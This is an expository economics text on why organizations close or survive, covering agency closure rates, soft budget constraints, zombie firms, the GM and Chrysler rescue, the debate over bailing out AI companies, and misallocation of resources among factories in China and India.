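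The length of the study period also matters. Boin and colleagues' 75% accumulated over more than seventy years, whereas another study in the review found that 109 of 153 organizations (71%) had ended in only 23. Kuipers and colleagues therefore divide each total by the number of years, which gives Lewis's agencies a closure rate of 1.2% a year. This understates the risk, because most of his agencies existed for only part of the period. His data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that each agency was open, and dividing the 251 closures by that number gives 3.8% a year. The same calculation for the New Deal organizations gives 47/1,854, or 2.5%.

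Private businesses end more often than government agencies. West, Bettencourt and Daepp found in *The mortality of companies* that half of the publicly traded companies in North America disappear within about ten years, whatever their age, which implies that about 7% disappear each year.

| Organizations | Share ending in an average year |
|---|---|
| Kaufman's federal organizations, 1923–1973 | 0.3% |
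| New Deal organizations, up to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | 2.5% |
| Federal agencies created from 1946, up to 1997 (Lewis) | 3.8% |
| Publicly traded North American companies, 1950–2009 (West and colleagues) | 7% |
| American manufacturing plants, 1980s (Cooper and colleagues) | 10.0% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. A company can leave the stock market because another firm buys it, and a firm can close one plant and keep the rest. Lewis's figure includes agencies whose staff carried on under a new name, so the rate at which federal work stopped must have been lower than 3.8%, although new federal agencies do end.

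### Why agencies close

These rates reveal little about the strength of selection, because the best-supported causes of closure have little to do with efficiency.

Lewis argued that an agency is most at risk when its creators' opponents come to power. He estimated that a surviving agency's chance of ending in a given year was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The chance was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. An agency that began under one party's unified control and then faced unified control by the other had more than three times the usual risk. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those that a president or department created by order.

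Politics also affects what people regard as failure. In the early 1950s, Congress investigated the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and both parties agreed that outsiders had influenced its loans. The Democrats mainly wanted to put it under a single administrator, while the Republicans wanted to abolish it. Agencies can even anger politicians by doing their job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress by forecasting cotton prices and Southern conservatives by surveying a community in Mississippi. The Eisenhower administration abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.

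The New Deal organizations are a partial exception. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of those that ended, so most were not ended by their creators' opponents. Many were emergency bodies, and closing such a body once the emergency has passed is little evidence that it performed badly. The eight that provided relief during the Depression lasted eight years on average.

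Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that agencies were less likely to end when the government's deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They explain this by the cost of closing an agency, since the government has to pay severance, win over the agency's supporters, and often fund a replacement. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the mid-1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, testified that most of its programmes would continue anyway. But according to Kuipers and colleagues, another study found no significant effect of budget pressure, and a third found that the effect depended on which party governed and how old the agency was.

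Carpenter and Lewis do leave some room for selection on performance. In their model, politicians cannot observe directly how well an agency works, so they learn from rare, costly events such as scandals and disasters. Because closure is hard to reverse, they wait for several such events before closing an agency. A new agency should therefore be fairly safe at first, and in the data the risk of closure was highest about five years after an agency began. In 1989, for example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board after many of the lenders it supervised had failed in the savings and loan crisis. But an office that takes twice as long as it should to issue permits may never cause a scandal. If politicians learn mainly from disasters, they will select agencies much less for everyday efficiency than for avoiding spectacular failure.

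One study in Kuipers and colleagues' review, *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015), tested directly whether agencies that perform badly are more likely to close. It examined British executive agencies, which have official performance targets, and found no association between an agency's results against its targets and its risk of ending. This is only partial evidence about efficiency, because an agency can meet its targets and still cost more than it should. The review's comparison across studies adds little, because its thirteen factors include an agency's age, its legal basis and changes of government, but not how well the agency did its job. Old agencies, regulators and agencies with a basis in law tend to last longer, but this does not show whether they are efficient. The US Geological Survey, for example, has survived since 1879 because Congress has kept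 funding it, and its age does not show whether another body could do the same work for less.

### American closures in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 a Republican president took office with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. By Lewis's estimates, agencies created under full Democratic control should then have been at their greatest risk. One was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which President Kennedy set up in 1961. In March 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the administration had cancelled 83% of its programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. This was a termination by almost any definition, because most of the work stopped as well. Yet USAID had survived earlier periods of full Republican control, so the theory identifies vulnerable agencies better than it predicts when they will close.

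The Department of Education, which dates from 1979, was equally exposed. In March 2025 President Trump ordered his education secretary to prepare to close it, but only Congress can abolish it. By the end of that year the department had lost nearly half its staff and begun moving programmes elsewhere, but it still existed. This fits Lewis's finding that a basis in law protects an agency, but the protection has limits. Congress gave USAID a basis in law in 1998, and the administration still emptied the agency without a vote in Congress to abolish it.

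The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private non-profit, created by Congress in 1967, that passed federal funds to radio and television stations. Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of its funding in July 2025, which led its board to vote in January 2026 to dissolve it. Meyer and Zucker's theory suggests the board might have kept the corporation going without funding, but with no money for salaries, few people who depended on it were left to defend it.

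Three prominent cases are a weak test, since a proper test would follow every agency at risk, including those nobody tried to close. But they illustrate how little an agency's closure can reveal about its efficiency. The administration said that USAID wasted money and did not serve American interests, while the agency's defenders pointed to the lives its health programmes had saved. The dispute was mostly about whether the United States should provide this aid at all, much less about whether another organization could deliver it more cheaply.

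## Soft budget constraints and rescues of firms thought too big to fail

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed after Congress cut off its funding. Many other organizations lose money year after year but stay open because someone covers their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that an organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to pay if it spends more than it earns. A corner shop usually has a hard budget constraint, because nobody will cover its losses once its savings and credit run out.

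### State firms in Hungary

Kornai developed the idea while studying Hungarian state firms in the 1970s. In 1968, Hungary's communist government had replaced most of its detailed production orders with instructions to earn a profit, but firms that lost money hardly ever closed. Ministries paid them subsidies, and tax offices excused them from taxes or let them pay late. The state bank lent to firms that could not repay, then extended the loans. Officials also let firms raise their prices to cover high costs. All of this was negotiable, so a manager whose firm was losing money could lobby for help instead of cutting waste.

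Kornai and the economist Ágnes Matits later compared Hungarian firms' profits before and after taxes and subsidies. In 1982, fewer than a quarter of the manufacturing firms that made a loss before these transfers still made one afterwards. Fewer than one in ten of the most profitable firms stayed in the top group. Firms were supposed to pursue profit, but their final profits depended heavily on taxes and subsidies.

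Kornai put more weight on the expectation of rescue than on the rescues themselves. An unforeseen rescue costs money once, but it cannot have changed how the firm behaved beforehand. Managers who expect to be rescued take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a production line that has a 30% chance of earning $20 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing. The average return is $6 million, so a firm that bears its own losses would turn the project down. If the state covers all losses, the firm gains $10 million when the line succeeds and loses nothing when it fails, so it goes ahead.

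The firm need not even be sure of rescue. If it thinks the state will cover a loss with probability p, its average gain in millions of dollars is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × (1 − p) × 10

This is positive whenever p is above about 57%. If a hundred firms believe p is that high and build their lines, together they will waste about $400 million on average. About thirty will succeed and never ask for help, so a count of rescues would miss many of the firms that took a bad gamble because they expected to be rescued.

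### Why funders keep paying

In Hungary the state owned both the firms and the bank, but private lenders also rescue borrowers who have performed poorly. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained why with a model in which every funder seeks a profit.

Suppose a bank has spent $1 million on a project and then learns that the project is bad. It will return nothing unless the bank spends another $1 million, in which case it will return $1.5 million. If the bank stops, it loses $1 million. If it continues, it spends $2 million in total and gets back $1.5 million, so it loses $500,000. Continuing is therefore better, although the bank should never have started the project.

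In the model, the people who propose projects know whether their project is bad, and they benefit from running it as long as the bank doesn't cut it off. If the bank could commit to refusing the second payment, those with bad projects would not apply. It can threaten to refuse, but they know it will be better off paying when the time comes. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, makes the general point that the creditor's tough stance is not credible, so it gives borrowers little reason to avoid failure.

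A bank may go on lending even if it understands all this. Suppose good projects cost 1 and return 1.4, while a quarter of all projects are bad and lose the bank 0.5 each. The bank earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.175 per project on average, so lending is still worthwhile. If nobody proposed bad projects, it would earn 0.4 on each project it funded.

Dewatripont and Maskin argued that small, separate lenders can find it easier to refuse further funding to a bad project. Suppose the first bank has no money left, so a second bank would have to lend the other 1 needed to finish the project. The second bank wants at least 1 back, which leaves the first bank no more than 0.5 of the 1.5 return. With less to gain, the first bank puts less work into supervising the project, and the return falls. If it falls below 1, no second bank will lend and the project ends, which gives people with bad projects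 less reason to apply. But good projects that take a long time to pay off may also fail to get funding.

A large lender could instead refuse one borrower to discourage others. In the example, refusing costs the lender 0.5 and each bad project deterred saves it 0.5, so deterring one project is enough to recover the loss. But this is worthwhile only if the lender cares about what happens later, and a minister who faces an election next year might prefer to avoid the closure now.

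### Why officials keep failing state firms

Guriev asks why governments keep inefficient state firms when private owners usually run them better. He studies economies where the state owns major firms but lets markets set prices. In his model, a politician wants state firms to be productive but cannot observe them closely, so an official supervises each firm. The politician pays the official a bonus if the firm does well and nothing if it fails.

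Suppose the firm's first investment fails, which suggests that the firm is badly run. Selling or closing it would serve the public, but would reveal the failure and cost the official the bonus. Spending another $100 million might give the firm a 20% chance of earning $200 million, so the state would lose $60 million on average. But the official prefers a 20% chance of a bonus to none, and so calls the payment an investment and keeps the firm going.

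The politician in the model understands this and still offers the bonus, because officials need some reason to supervise firms carefully. Guriev's explanation therefore doesn't require corrupt or ignorant politicians. But it holds only under certain assumptions, and he did not test it on data. He also lists simpler explanations, such as ideology, the difficulty of compensating workers who lose their jobs, and the usefulness of state firms for rewarding political allies.

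Rescues also hurt efficient rivals. When managers of state firms expect a bailout, they can pay more for workers and capital, which raises costs for private firms that cannot expect one. Guriev calls this extra cost a "bailout tax". The state firms that survive may even end up larger and more profitable than the surviving private firms, despite being less efficient. Anyone who compared only the survivors' profits would wrongly conclude that the state ran its firms well.

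Guriev reports that firms in most countries became more productive after privatization. In Russia, though, privatized firms at first lagged behind state firms in productivity growth. The privatized firms overtook the state firms in the early 2000s, as the government adopted a more cautious budget. The timing fits the idea that private ownership works better once the state stops rescuing firms, but Russia was also recovering from a financial crisis and benefiting from higher oil prices.

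### China's restructuring of the late 1990s

In 1997 China's leaders decided to stop supporting most of the country's weak state firms. Under a policy known as "grasp the large, let go of the small", the state would keep and reorganize its largest firms and sell, merge or close most of the others.

The number of state-controlled industrial firms in China's official statistics fell from about 65,000 in 1998 to 21,000 in 2007. Employment in state organizations fell from about 113 million in 1995 to 65 million in 2005, and by the government's count, state firms laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. Closures explain only part of these declines, because many of the firms that left the statistics had new owners or had joined larger groups.

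In *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*, Hsieh and Song (2015) followed industrial firms over the same period. The state firms that closed were smaller than the others and got less output from their workers and capital. TFP grew faster among state firms than among private ones, and Hsieh and Song attributed 20% of China's overall TFP growth from 1998 to 2007 to the reform of the state sector. The firms that closed once support ended tended to be the weakest, which is strong evidence that soft budgets had been protecting inefficient firms.

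State firms' budget constraints hardened only partly. The firms continued to produce much less per unit of capital than private firms, as one would expect if they could still borrow cheaply. The government also had to rescue the banks that had financed the old losses. Around 1999 it set up four companies that took over about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans from the big state banks.

### Zombie firms

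A zombie firm stays in business even though its profits cannot cover its interest payments. The term became common in Japan, where share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s and left many companies unable to repay their banks. Most of the banks were private, yet they kept lending to these companies.

A bank's own weakness can make it lenient. Suppose a bank has lent 1,000, of which 80 is its own capital and the rest is other people's money. One borrower owes 100 and cannot pay its interest of 5. If the bank forces the borrower to close and recovers 40, it has to record a loss of 60, which leaves it with 20 of capital and probably in trouble with its regulator. If it instead lends the borrower another 5 to pay the interest, the loan still looks sound. The bank has put off its own crisis by a year, and it may hope that the borrower will recover in the meantime.

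In *Unnatural Selection*, a study of Japanese bank lending, Peek and Rosengren (2005) found that firms in worse financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit, especially from banks whose capital was close to the legal minimum. This reversed the usual selection, in which stronger firms get credit more easily.

In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) counted a firm as a zombie if it paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would normally pay. By the early 2000s, about 30% of listed firms in the industries they studied met this test. Industries with more zombies created fewer jobs, and their healthy firms invested less. By staying open, zombies kept prices down and wages up, so a new firm had to be unusually productive to make a profit.

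Later studies mostly look at whether a firm's profits cover its interest. Banerjee and Hofmann (2020), in *Corporate zombies*, counted a listed firm as a zombie if its profits had not covered its interest for two years and investors rated its prospects poorly. In 14 rich countries, the share of zombies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. An analysis published by the Associated Press in 2024 counted nearly 7,000 listed companies worldwide, including about 2,000 in the United States, whose earnings had not covered their interest for three years. In Japan, the research company Teikoku Databank estimated that about 228,000 companies, or 15.5%, were zombies in the 2023 financial year, after the government backed interest-free loans to small firms during the pandemic.

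These figures are not directly comparable, and they do not show how many firms survive only because of soft budgets. A firm can fail the interest test without any favours from a bank, for example while its shareholders cover its losses as it develops a drug, and a weak firm can pass if its bank cuts the interest rate far enough. Banerjee and Hofmann also found that about 60% of zombies eventually stopped being zombies and 25% left the market, though those that recovered often relapsed and performed worse than firms that had never been zombies.

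### When closure would hurt others

The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model rescues a borrower to reduce its own losses. A government may lose money rescuing a firm because closure would hurt other people more. If a rescue costs taxpayers $10 billion but closure would cost suppliers, customers and lenders $30 billion, the rescue leaves the country $20 billion better off. People call a firm "too big to fail" when they think its closure would do this kind of damage. The phrase became popular in 1984, after American regulators protected every depositor and lender at Continental Illinois, a large bank that held deposits from many smaller ones.

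This gives a reason to rescue even a badly run firm. But it also protects firms because they are large or have many creditors, whether or not they are efficient. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the firm less interest, which helps it grow and makes a rescue more likely. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, showed that small banks can gain similar protection by failing together. A regulator can let one bank close while others buy its business, but if all of them are in trouble, nobody is left to buy them. Each bank therefore has a reason to make the same risky investments as its rivals.

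Governments can sometimes prevent the wider damage without saving the organization. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, American regulators guaranteed all its deposits, but its shareholders lost their money and another bank bought much of its business. This is easier to do with a bank, whose deposits can move to another bank in a weekend, than with a carmaker that has dozens of factories.

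### The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler

The US rescues of General Motors and Chrysler are a good test of the case for intervention because both companies had been losing ground before the crisis. Chrysler had already needed $1.5 billion of federal loan guarantees around 1980. In late 2008, car sales collapsed and both companies ran short of cash. The Bush administration lent them $17.4 billion that December, and the Obama administration then took over the rescue.

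The usual remedy for a troubled American company is Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which it keeps operating while a court reduces its debts. But it still needs money to pay its workers and suppliers meanwhile, and in early 2009 private lenders would not provide General Motors and Chrysler with enough. Without a government rescue, both would probably have closed. Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, supported helping them, although Ford could have taken many of their customers. The three companies shared many suppliers, and Ford feared that a collapse would ruin those suppliers too.

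The government attached severe conditions to its rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. It rejected both companies' first recovery plans and forced General Motors' chief executive to resign. Both companies went through bankruptcy. General Motors' old shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders exchanged about $27 billion of debt for a small stake in the new company. General Motors also gave up four brands and closed factories, while Fiat took over the management of Chrysler. Guriev notes that removing chief executives and wiping out shareholders sets the rescues after 2008 apart from the classic soft budget constraint. A manager who expects this kind of rescue has much less reason to gamble than a Hungarian manager did. The prospect of such a rescue can still reassure lenders and workers, and critics complained that the union's fund for retired workers did better than the bondholders.

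The Treasury put about $80 billion into the carmakers and their finance companies and recovered about $70 billion. General Motors made a profit in 2010 and sold shares to the public that November. The Center for Automotive Research, an industry research group, estimated that rescuing General Motors had saved 1.2 million jobs. The Treasury lost about $11 billion on the company, or roughly $9,000 per job saved if the estimate is right. The estimate depends on how much of the supply chain would have collapsed without the rescue and how quickly other carmakers would have hired. If the rescue saved only a tenth as many jobs, the loss was about $90,000 per job.

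The case for saving Chrysler was weaker than the case for saving General Motors. In *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler*, Goolsbee and Krueger (2015), who had both advised President Obama, write that his advisers disagreed about Chrysler, partly because many of its customers would have bought from General Motors or Ford if it had closed. Selection is supposed to move customers from failing firms to their competitors in this way, and the rescue prevented it. But the rescue did not stop General Motors from losing market share afterwards, from about 22% of American car sales in 2008 to about 17% in 2019.

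### Politically connected firms

A government can claim to be protecting the public when it rescues a firm because of the firm's political connections. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) studied 450 firms in 35 countries in which a top manager or large shareholder was a senior politician or close to one. It compared each with a firm of similar size from the same country and industry. Between 1997 and 2002, governments rescued 11.3% of the connected firms and 4.4% of the comparison firms.

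Matching by size makes it unlikely that connected firms got more help just because their closure would have done more damage. They might still have mattered more for other reasons, such as being the main employer in a poor region. But among rescued firms, the connected ones performed worse than the others at the time and afterwards, as we would expect if political ties could win help for firms with poor prospects. Unlike the people inside a failing organization who resist its closure, a connected firm's allies can use public money to keep it open.

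### Public backing for AI companies

The argument over rescues reached the AI industry in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help the company borrow. She soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from the political action committee The People United, quotes the remark along with OpenAI's request to the White House for tax credits and loans.

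David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, answered Friar by ruling out a bailout. He said the United States had at least five major developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. Later that month he warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. That risk weakens his case against a bailout, though the two remarks are compatible. The country could easily do without one developer if its rivals were healthy, but if a fall in demand hit all of them and their lenders at once, the government would face the problem Acharya and Yorulmazer described.

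The industry has since become large enough to make that a serious concern. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, puts AI at 3.6% of the American economy and investment in it at nearly $1 trillion in 2026. He is most worried about debt. Banks, insurers and pension funds have lent to data-centre projects through complicated company structures that make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

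Debt is a better guide to the danger than share prices. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, estimates that American shares would lose about $40 trillion if they returned to their historical average value relative to profits. Such a loss would reduce spending, but shareholders' losses do not by themselves cause defaults. Baker also notes that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell 40% even as Chinese AI's share of the world market grew.

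Opposition to a rescue comes from both parties. In October 2026, the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a resolution against federal help for AI companies or their lenders if AI losses make them insolvent (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution (Casar 2026) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, debt guarantees and capital injections, and calls for ordinary bankruptcy instead. On the right, Horowitz accuses Republicans of leading a return to the policies of 2008 (Horowitz 2026, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*).

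Bankruptcy would probably do less damage to an AI company's customers than to a carmaker's. A new owner could buy the data centres and models and keep them running with far fewer staff. But as with General Motors, someone would have to pay for electricity and engineers until then, and private lenders might refuse in a crisis. National security is another argument for public backing, since a government that depends on a developer may not want a foreign rival to overtake the developer or buy its technology.

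Some critics argue that the rescue has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser regulation and tax relief. The covert kind resembles what Kornai saw in Hungary. Their main example is a bill that would make it easier to build data centres and their power supplies, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and the House has yet to approve. Calling this a bailout seems a stretch, because the bill offers no money to failing companies and would help healthy ones just as much. They make a stronger point about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which exempted some data-centre debt from important rules. The exemption makes the debt easier to sell on to other investors and could spread the losses if the projects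 fail.

The White House has also shown that it will intervene for an AI company it considers important. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, over affairs with an employee and a suspected Chinese spy. Osmonbekov's *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that President Trump and other officials lobbied the board, which reinstated him after 11 days. Trump said he had assured the board that his administration would not punish the company for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it took Huang back. Although Nvidia was not failing, the intervention gives investors some reason to expect help in a real crisis, especially since Trump has staked the country's economic growth on AI, according to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back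 on top* (2026).

Public ownership could strengthen that expectation. The government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Osmonbekov reports that the administration has announced 49 investments in companies, worth $30.8 billion, since January 2025. In June 2026 Trump said that a partnership between the public and AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Altman's idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their shares to public funds. By October, Trump was saying the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

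A stake would give the public a share of the profits, and in a rescue it would make the old shareholders pay part of the cost. It would also put officials in the position Guriev describes, where closing a failing company means admitting that their own investment failed. Rivals without a public owner might then pay the bailout tax through higher prices for chips and electricity and higher wages for engineers.

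Schiff wants Congress to rule out a bailout now, before companies borrow more on the assumption that they will get one. As in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, that promise is easy to make today but may be very expensive to keep. Casar's resolution would not bind anyone even if the House passed it. The law is stricter than it was in 2008, since the Federal Reserve can no longer make emergency loans to a single failing company, but Congress could change the law in a crisis. Schiff himself recalls that members of both parties reluctantly approved a rescue in 2008. His other proposal, that regulators should reduce the risks to banks and pension funds before a crisis, is more promising, because a government can refuse a rescue more convincingly if the lenders can survive without one.

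## Policies that keep low-productivity firms alive in India and China

Cheap loans, tax breaks and limits on large rivals can protect thousands of inefficient firms long before any of them needs a rescue to stay open. Because much of this help is hard to observe, economists have tried to infer it from how firms use labour and capital. In the best-known attempt, *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, Hsieh and Klenow (2008) estimated how much more the two countries' factories could make with the same workers and machines.

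### How revenue per worker can reveal a subsidy

Suppose two workshops make identical shirts that sell for $10 each. With n workers, each workshop makes 10,000 × √n shirts a year, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The wage is $25,000, but the government pays half of it at the first workshop. That workshop hires 16 workers, the point at which another would add only $12,500 of revenue. The second workshop pays the full wage and stops at four. Together they make 40,000 + 20,000 = 60,000 shirts.

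If each workshop had ten workers, the two would make about 63,200 shirts, 5% more with the same 20 people. Someone unaware of the subsidy could still spot the problem, because revenue per worker is $25,000 at the first workshop and $50,000 at the second.

Hsieh and Klenow apply this logic to both labour and capital. In their model, a firm's profit is

profit = (1 − t) × revenue − wages − (1 + k) × normal cost of capital

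A firm's revenue TFP is proportional to (1 + k)^a / (1 − t), where t is the tax rate on output (negative for a subsidy), k is the extra cost the firm pays for capital as a fraction of the normal cost, and a is the weight on capital. If a is 0.5 and a firm without political connections pays twice the normal cost of capital, its revenue TFP will be about 1.41 times that of a firm that pays the normal cost. Without taxes, subsidies or barriers, every firm in an industry would have the same revenue TFP, because more efficient firms would expand and cut their prices until their revenue TFP matched that of other firms.

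Revenue TFP therefore reflects the policy but not the firm's efficiency. Suppose the subsidized workshop makes half as many shirts as the other with the same number of workers. It would hire one worker without the subsidy but hires four with it, as many as its more efficient rival. Its revenue per worker is still $25,000, as it was when the two workshops were equally efficient. Low revenue TFP is a sign that a firm is too large, but the firm may or may not be badly run.

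### The estimates for China and India

Hsieh and Klenow used surveys of about 40,000 Indian plants a year from 1987 to 1994, and of 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms a year from 1998 to 2005. They compared these with more than 160,000 plants in each American manufacturing census. The Indian survey left out the smallest workshops, and the Chinese one left out private firms with revenue below about $600,000.

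| | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 90–10 ratio of revenue TFP over three survey years | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Output gain if revenue TFP were equal within each industry, latest year | 87% | 128% | 43% |
| Output gain from matching American allocation, latest year | 30% | 59% | – |

The American ratio is higher than Syverson's 1.9 partly because Hsieh and Klenow subtracted the cost of materials from revenue, which widens the gaps between plants. If two plants each spend $60 on materials and have revenues of $100 and $120, the second has 20% more revenue but 50% more left after paying for materials.

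The output gains depend mainly on the spread of revenue TFP. If log revenue TFP has a bell-shaped distribution with variance V, and s is the elasticity of substitution between plants' products, the gain from equalizing it is

gain = e^(sV/2) − 1

Hsieh and Klenow set s at 3, towards the low end of other researchers' estimates. With that value and a V of about 0.24 for the United States in 1997, the formula gives 43%, which matches their direct calculation. Raising s to 5 increases the gain for India from 128% to 230%.

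Hsieh and Klenow treated the American figure as a rough measure of everything that makes revenue TFP vary in a country with few distortions, including errors in the data, and not as the amount that American policy wasted. They divided India's ratio of potential to actual output, 2.28, by America's, 1.43, and estimated that matching American allocation would have raised India's output by 59% in 1994, up from 40% in 1987. The estimated gain for China fell from 50% in 1998 to 30% in 2005.

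By their rough calculation, misallocation accounted for about half of China's manufacturing TFP gap with the United States and a third of India's. More efficient plants also tended to have higher revenue TFP, as though governments taxed efficiency. Klenow (2022), in lecture slides on misallocation, describes this pattern as especially strong in developing economies. But errors in the data could create the same pattern, because a plant that overstates its revenue will appear to have both higher efficiency and higher revenue TFP.

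Data on plant closures measure selection more directly. Hsieh and Klenow estimated each plant's physical productivity from its revenue and an assumed elasticity of substitution between plants' products (s). A plant 63% less productive than another (one log point) was 5.0 percentage points more likely to close in China, 3.9 points in the United States and 2.7 points in India. India also had many more very unproductive plants than the United States. Both findings are consistent with Indian policy protecting weak plants, but noisier Indian records could have a similar effect. The output estimates can't distinguish between these explanations, because Hsieh and Klenow held the number of firms fixed and did not model how policy affects openings and closures.

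### Other reasons for the gaps

Revenue per unit of input (revenue TFP) can differ between firms that face identical policies. A factory whose orders have just doubled will have high revenue per worker until it can hire. Hsieh and Klenow checked whether such shocks could explain why the gaps between plants are wider in China and India than in the United States. Plants' fortunes were only 1% more volatile in China than in the United States and 10% more volatile in India, while revenue TFP varied about 50% more in both countries. Bigger shocks are therefore an unlikely explanation, but hiring and investing may cost more in China and India for reasons unrelated to policy.

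Differences in technology and pricing are harder to rule out. The model assumes that all plants in an industry use capital and labour in the same proportions unless something distorts their choices, and that they all charge the same markup over cost. A workshop that uses sewing machines instead of extra tailors, or has loyal customers who accept high prices, will therefore look distorted. In *Misallocation Measures*, Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson showed that differences in revenue TFP translate into distortions in only one theoretical case, which requires strict assumptions about both demand and production. Hsieh and Klenow tested the assumption about capital and labour by attributing all differences in their mix to technology. The estimated gains from matching American allocation fell to 23–45% in China and 32–39% in India, so most of the original estimate remained.

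Changing the assumptions can even reverse the measured trend. *Returns to Scale, Productivity Measurement, and Trends in U.S. Manufacturing Misallocation* (Ho and Ruzic, 2021) finds that measured misallocation in American manufacturing fell by 13% between 1982 and 2007 if markups and returns to scale are allowed to differ between industries, but rose by 29% under the usual assumptions.

The US Census Bureau edits its factory data heavily, but Rotemberg and White confirmed with India's statistics ministry that its central office did not edit the Indian survey at all. After removing extreme values, they found that the allocation of resources among American factories looked about five times as efficient in the edited data for 2002 and 2007 as in the raw data. That difference is far larger than the one Hsieh and Klenow found between the United States and India. About two-thirds of it came from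 edits that other countries would find difficult or impossible to copy, such as those based on payroll tax records. The measured gap between the two countries may therefore partly reflect differences in how they edit their data.

The correction for measurement error by Bils and colleagues instead suggests that India allocates resources less efficiently than the United States. Without the correction, perfect allocation would raise output by 111% in India and 123% in the United States, so India would seem to allocate its resources slightly better. With it, the gains were 89% and 49%. The corrected figures imply that India would gain about 27% from matching American allocation (1.89/1.49). That is roughly half of Hsieh and Klenow's figure for 1994, though Bils and colleagues used later data and a somewhat different model. Some of the remaining gap may also be error, because the correction cannot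 detect errors proportional to a plant's size, such as when each manager understates revenue by a different percentage.

The United States has become a less convincing benchmark too. In 2026, Blackwood and colleagues reported that measured misallocation had risen across American manufacturing over several decades, although a few industries accounted for more than half of the decline in efficiency. American policy is unlikely to have become so much more distorting in so many industries. Some of the rise probably comes from changes in markups, technology or the cost of adjusting employment.

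Even if the gaps are real, they do not show which policies caused them. Differences in ownership, age, size and region together accounted for 10% of the variation in revenue TFP within industries in China and less than 5% in India. Better evidence comes from cases where a government removed a particular protection and researchers could follow the same firms before and after.

### Indian products reserved for small firms

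In 1967, India's government reserved 47 products for small manufacturers, hoping to create jobs. By 1996 the list had grown to more than 1,000, from bricks to shopping bags, and an official committee called the choice of products arbitrary. From 1999, a manufacturer counted as small if its plant and machinery had originally cost no more than 10 million rupees, about $230,000 at the time. Larger firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but only at their existing output. Larger firms could start making a reserved product, or expand their output of one, only if they exported most of what they made.

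The policy protected small producers from large ones. It also discouraged good small producers from growing, because a workshop that outgrew the limit would have its output capped.

India began removing products from its reserved list in 1997, removed most of them between 2002 and 2008, and removed the last in 2015. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) covers about 30,000 plants a year from 2000 to 2007. At the start, 26% of them made at least one reserved product. Because products came off the list in different years, the researchers could compare plants that had just lost protection with plants that still had it.

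| Change after the reservation ended | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Established producers below the size limit | −6% | −6% |
| Established producers above the limit | +4% | +5% |
| New producers below the limit | no clear change | +27% |
| New producers above the limit | +14% | +17% |

Investment grew most among established plants with 9 to 10 million rupees of machinery, just below the limit. This is strong evidence that the policy had held them back, since nothing else about that size should have made them expand suddenly. The growth of small newcomers suggests that the policy had also discouraged some of the small firms it was meant to help, perhaps because they knew they could never grow.

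These findings avoid most of the objections to Hsieh and Klenow's method because they do not assume that all plants have the same technology or markup. They could still be biased if officials lifted restrictions on products whose markets were already growing. Martin and colleagues found no sign of unusual growth beforehand, and the effects largely disappeared when they assigned false removal dates to random products.

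The effect on productivity is much less clear. For the average product, the number of plants making it rose by 15%, employment by about 50%, capital by 46% and output by 34%. Output per worker fell by 12%. Newcomers may have needed time to learn, and the deflators may have missed price cuts caused by the new competition and so understated output growth. The product figures also exclude any gains in the industries that the workers left. But average output per worker across the affected districts did not rise measurably.

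The reform did not quickly drive the protected plants out of business. The small established producers shrank by only 6% on average. Some may have closed, but Martin and colleagues could measure changes only at plants surveyed at least twice, so their figures do not show how many.

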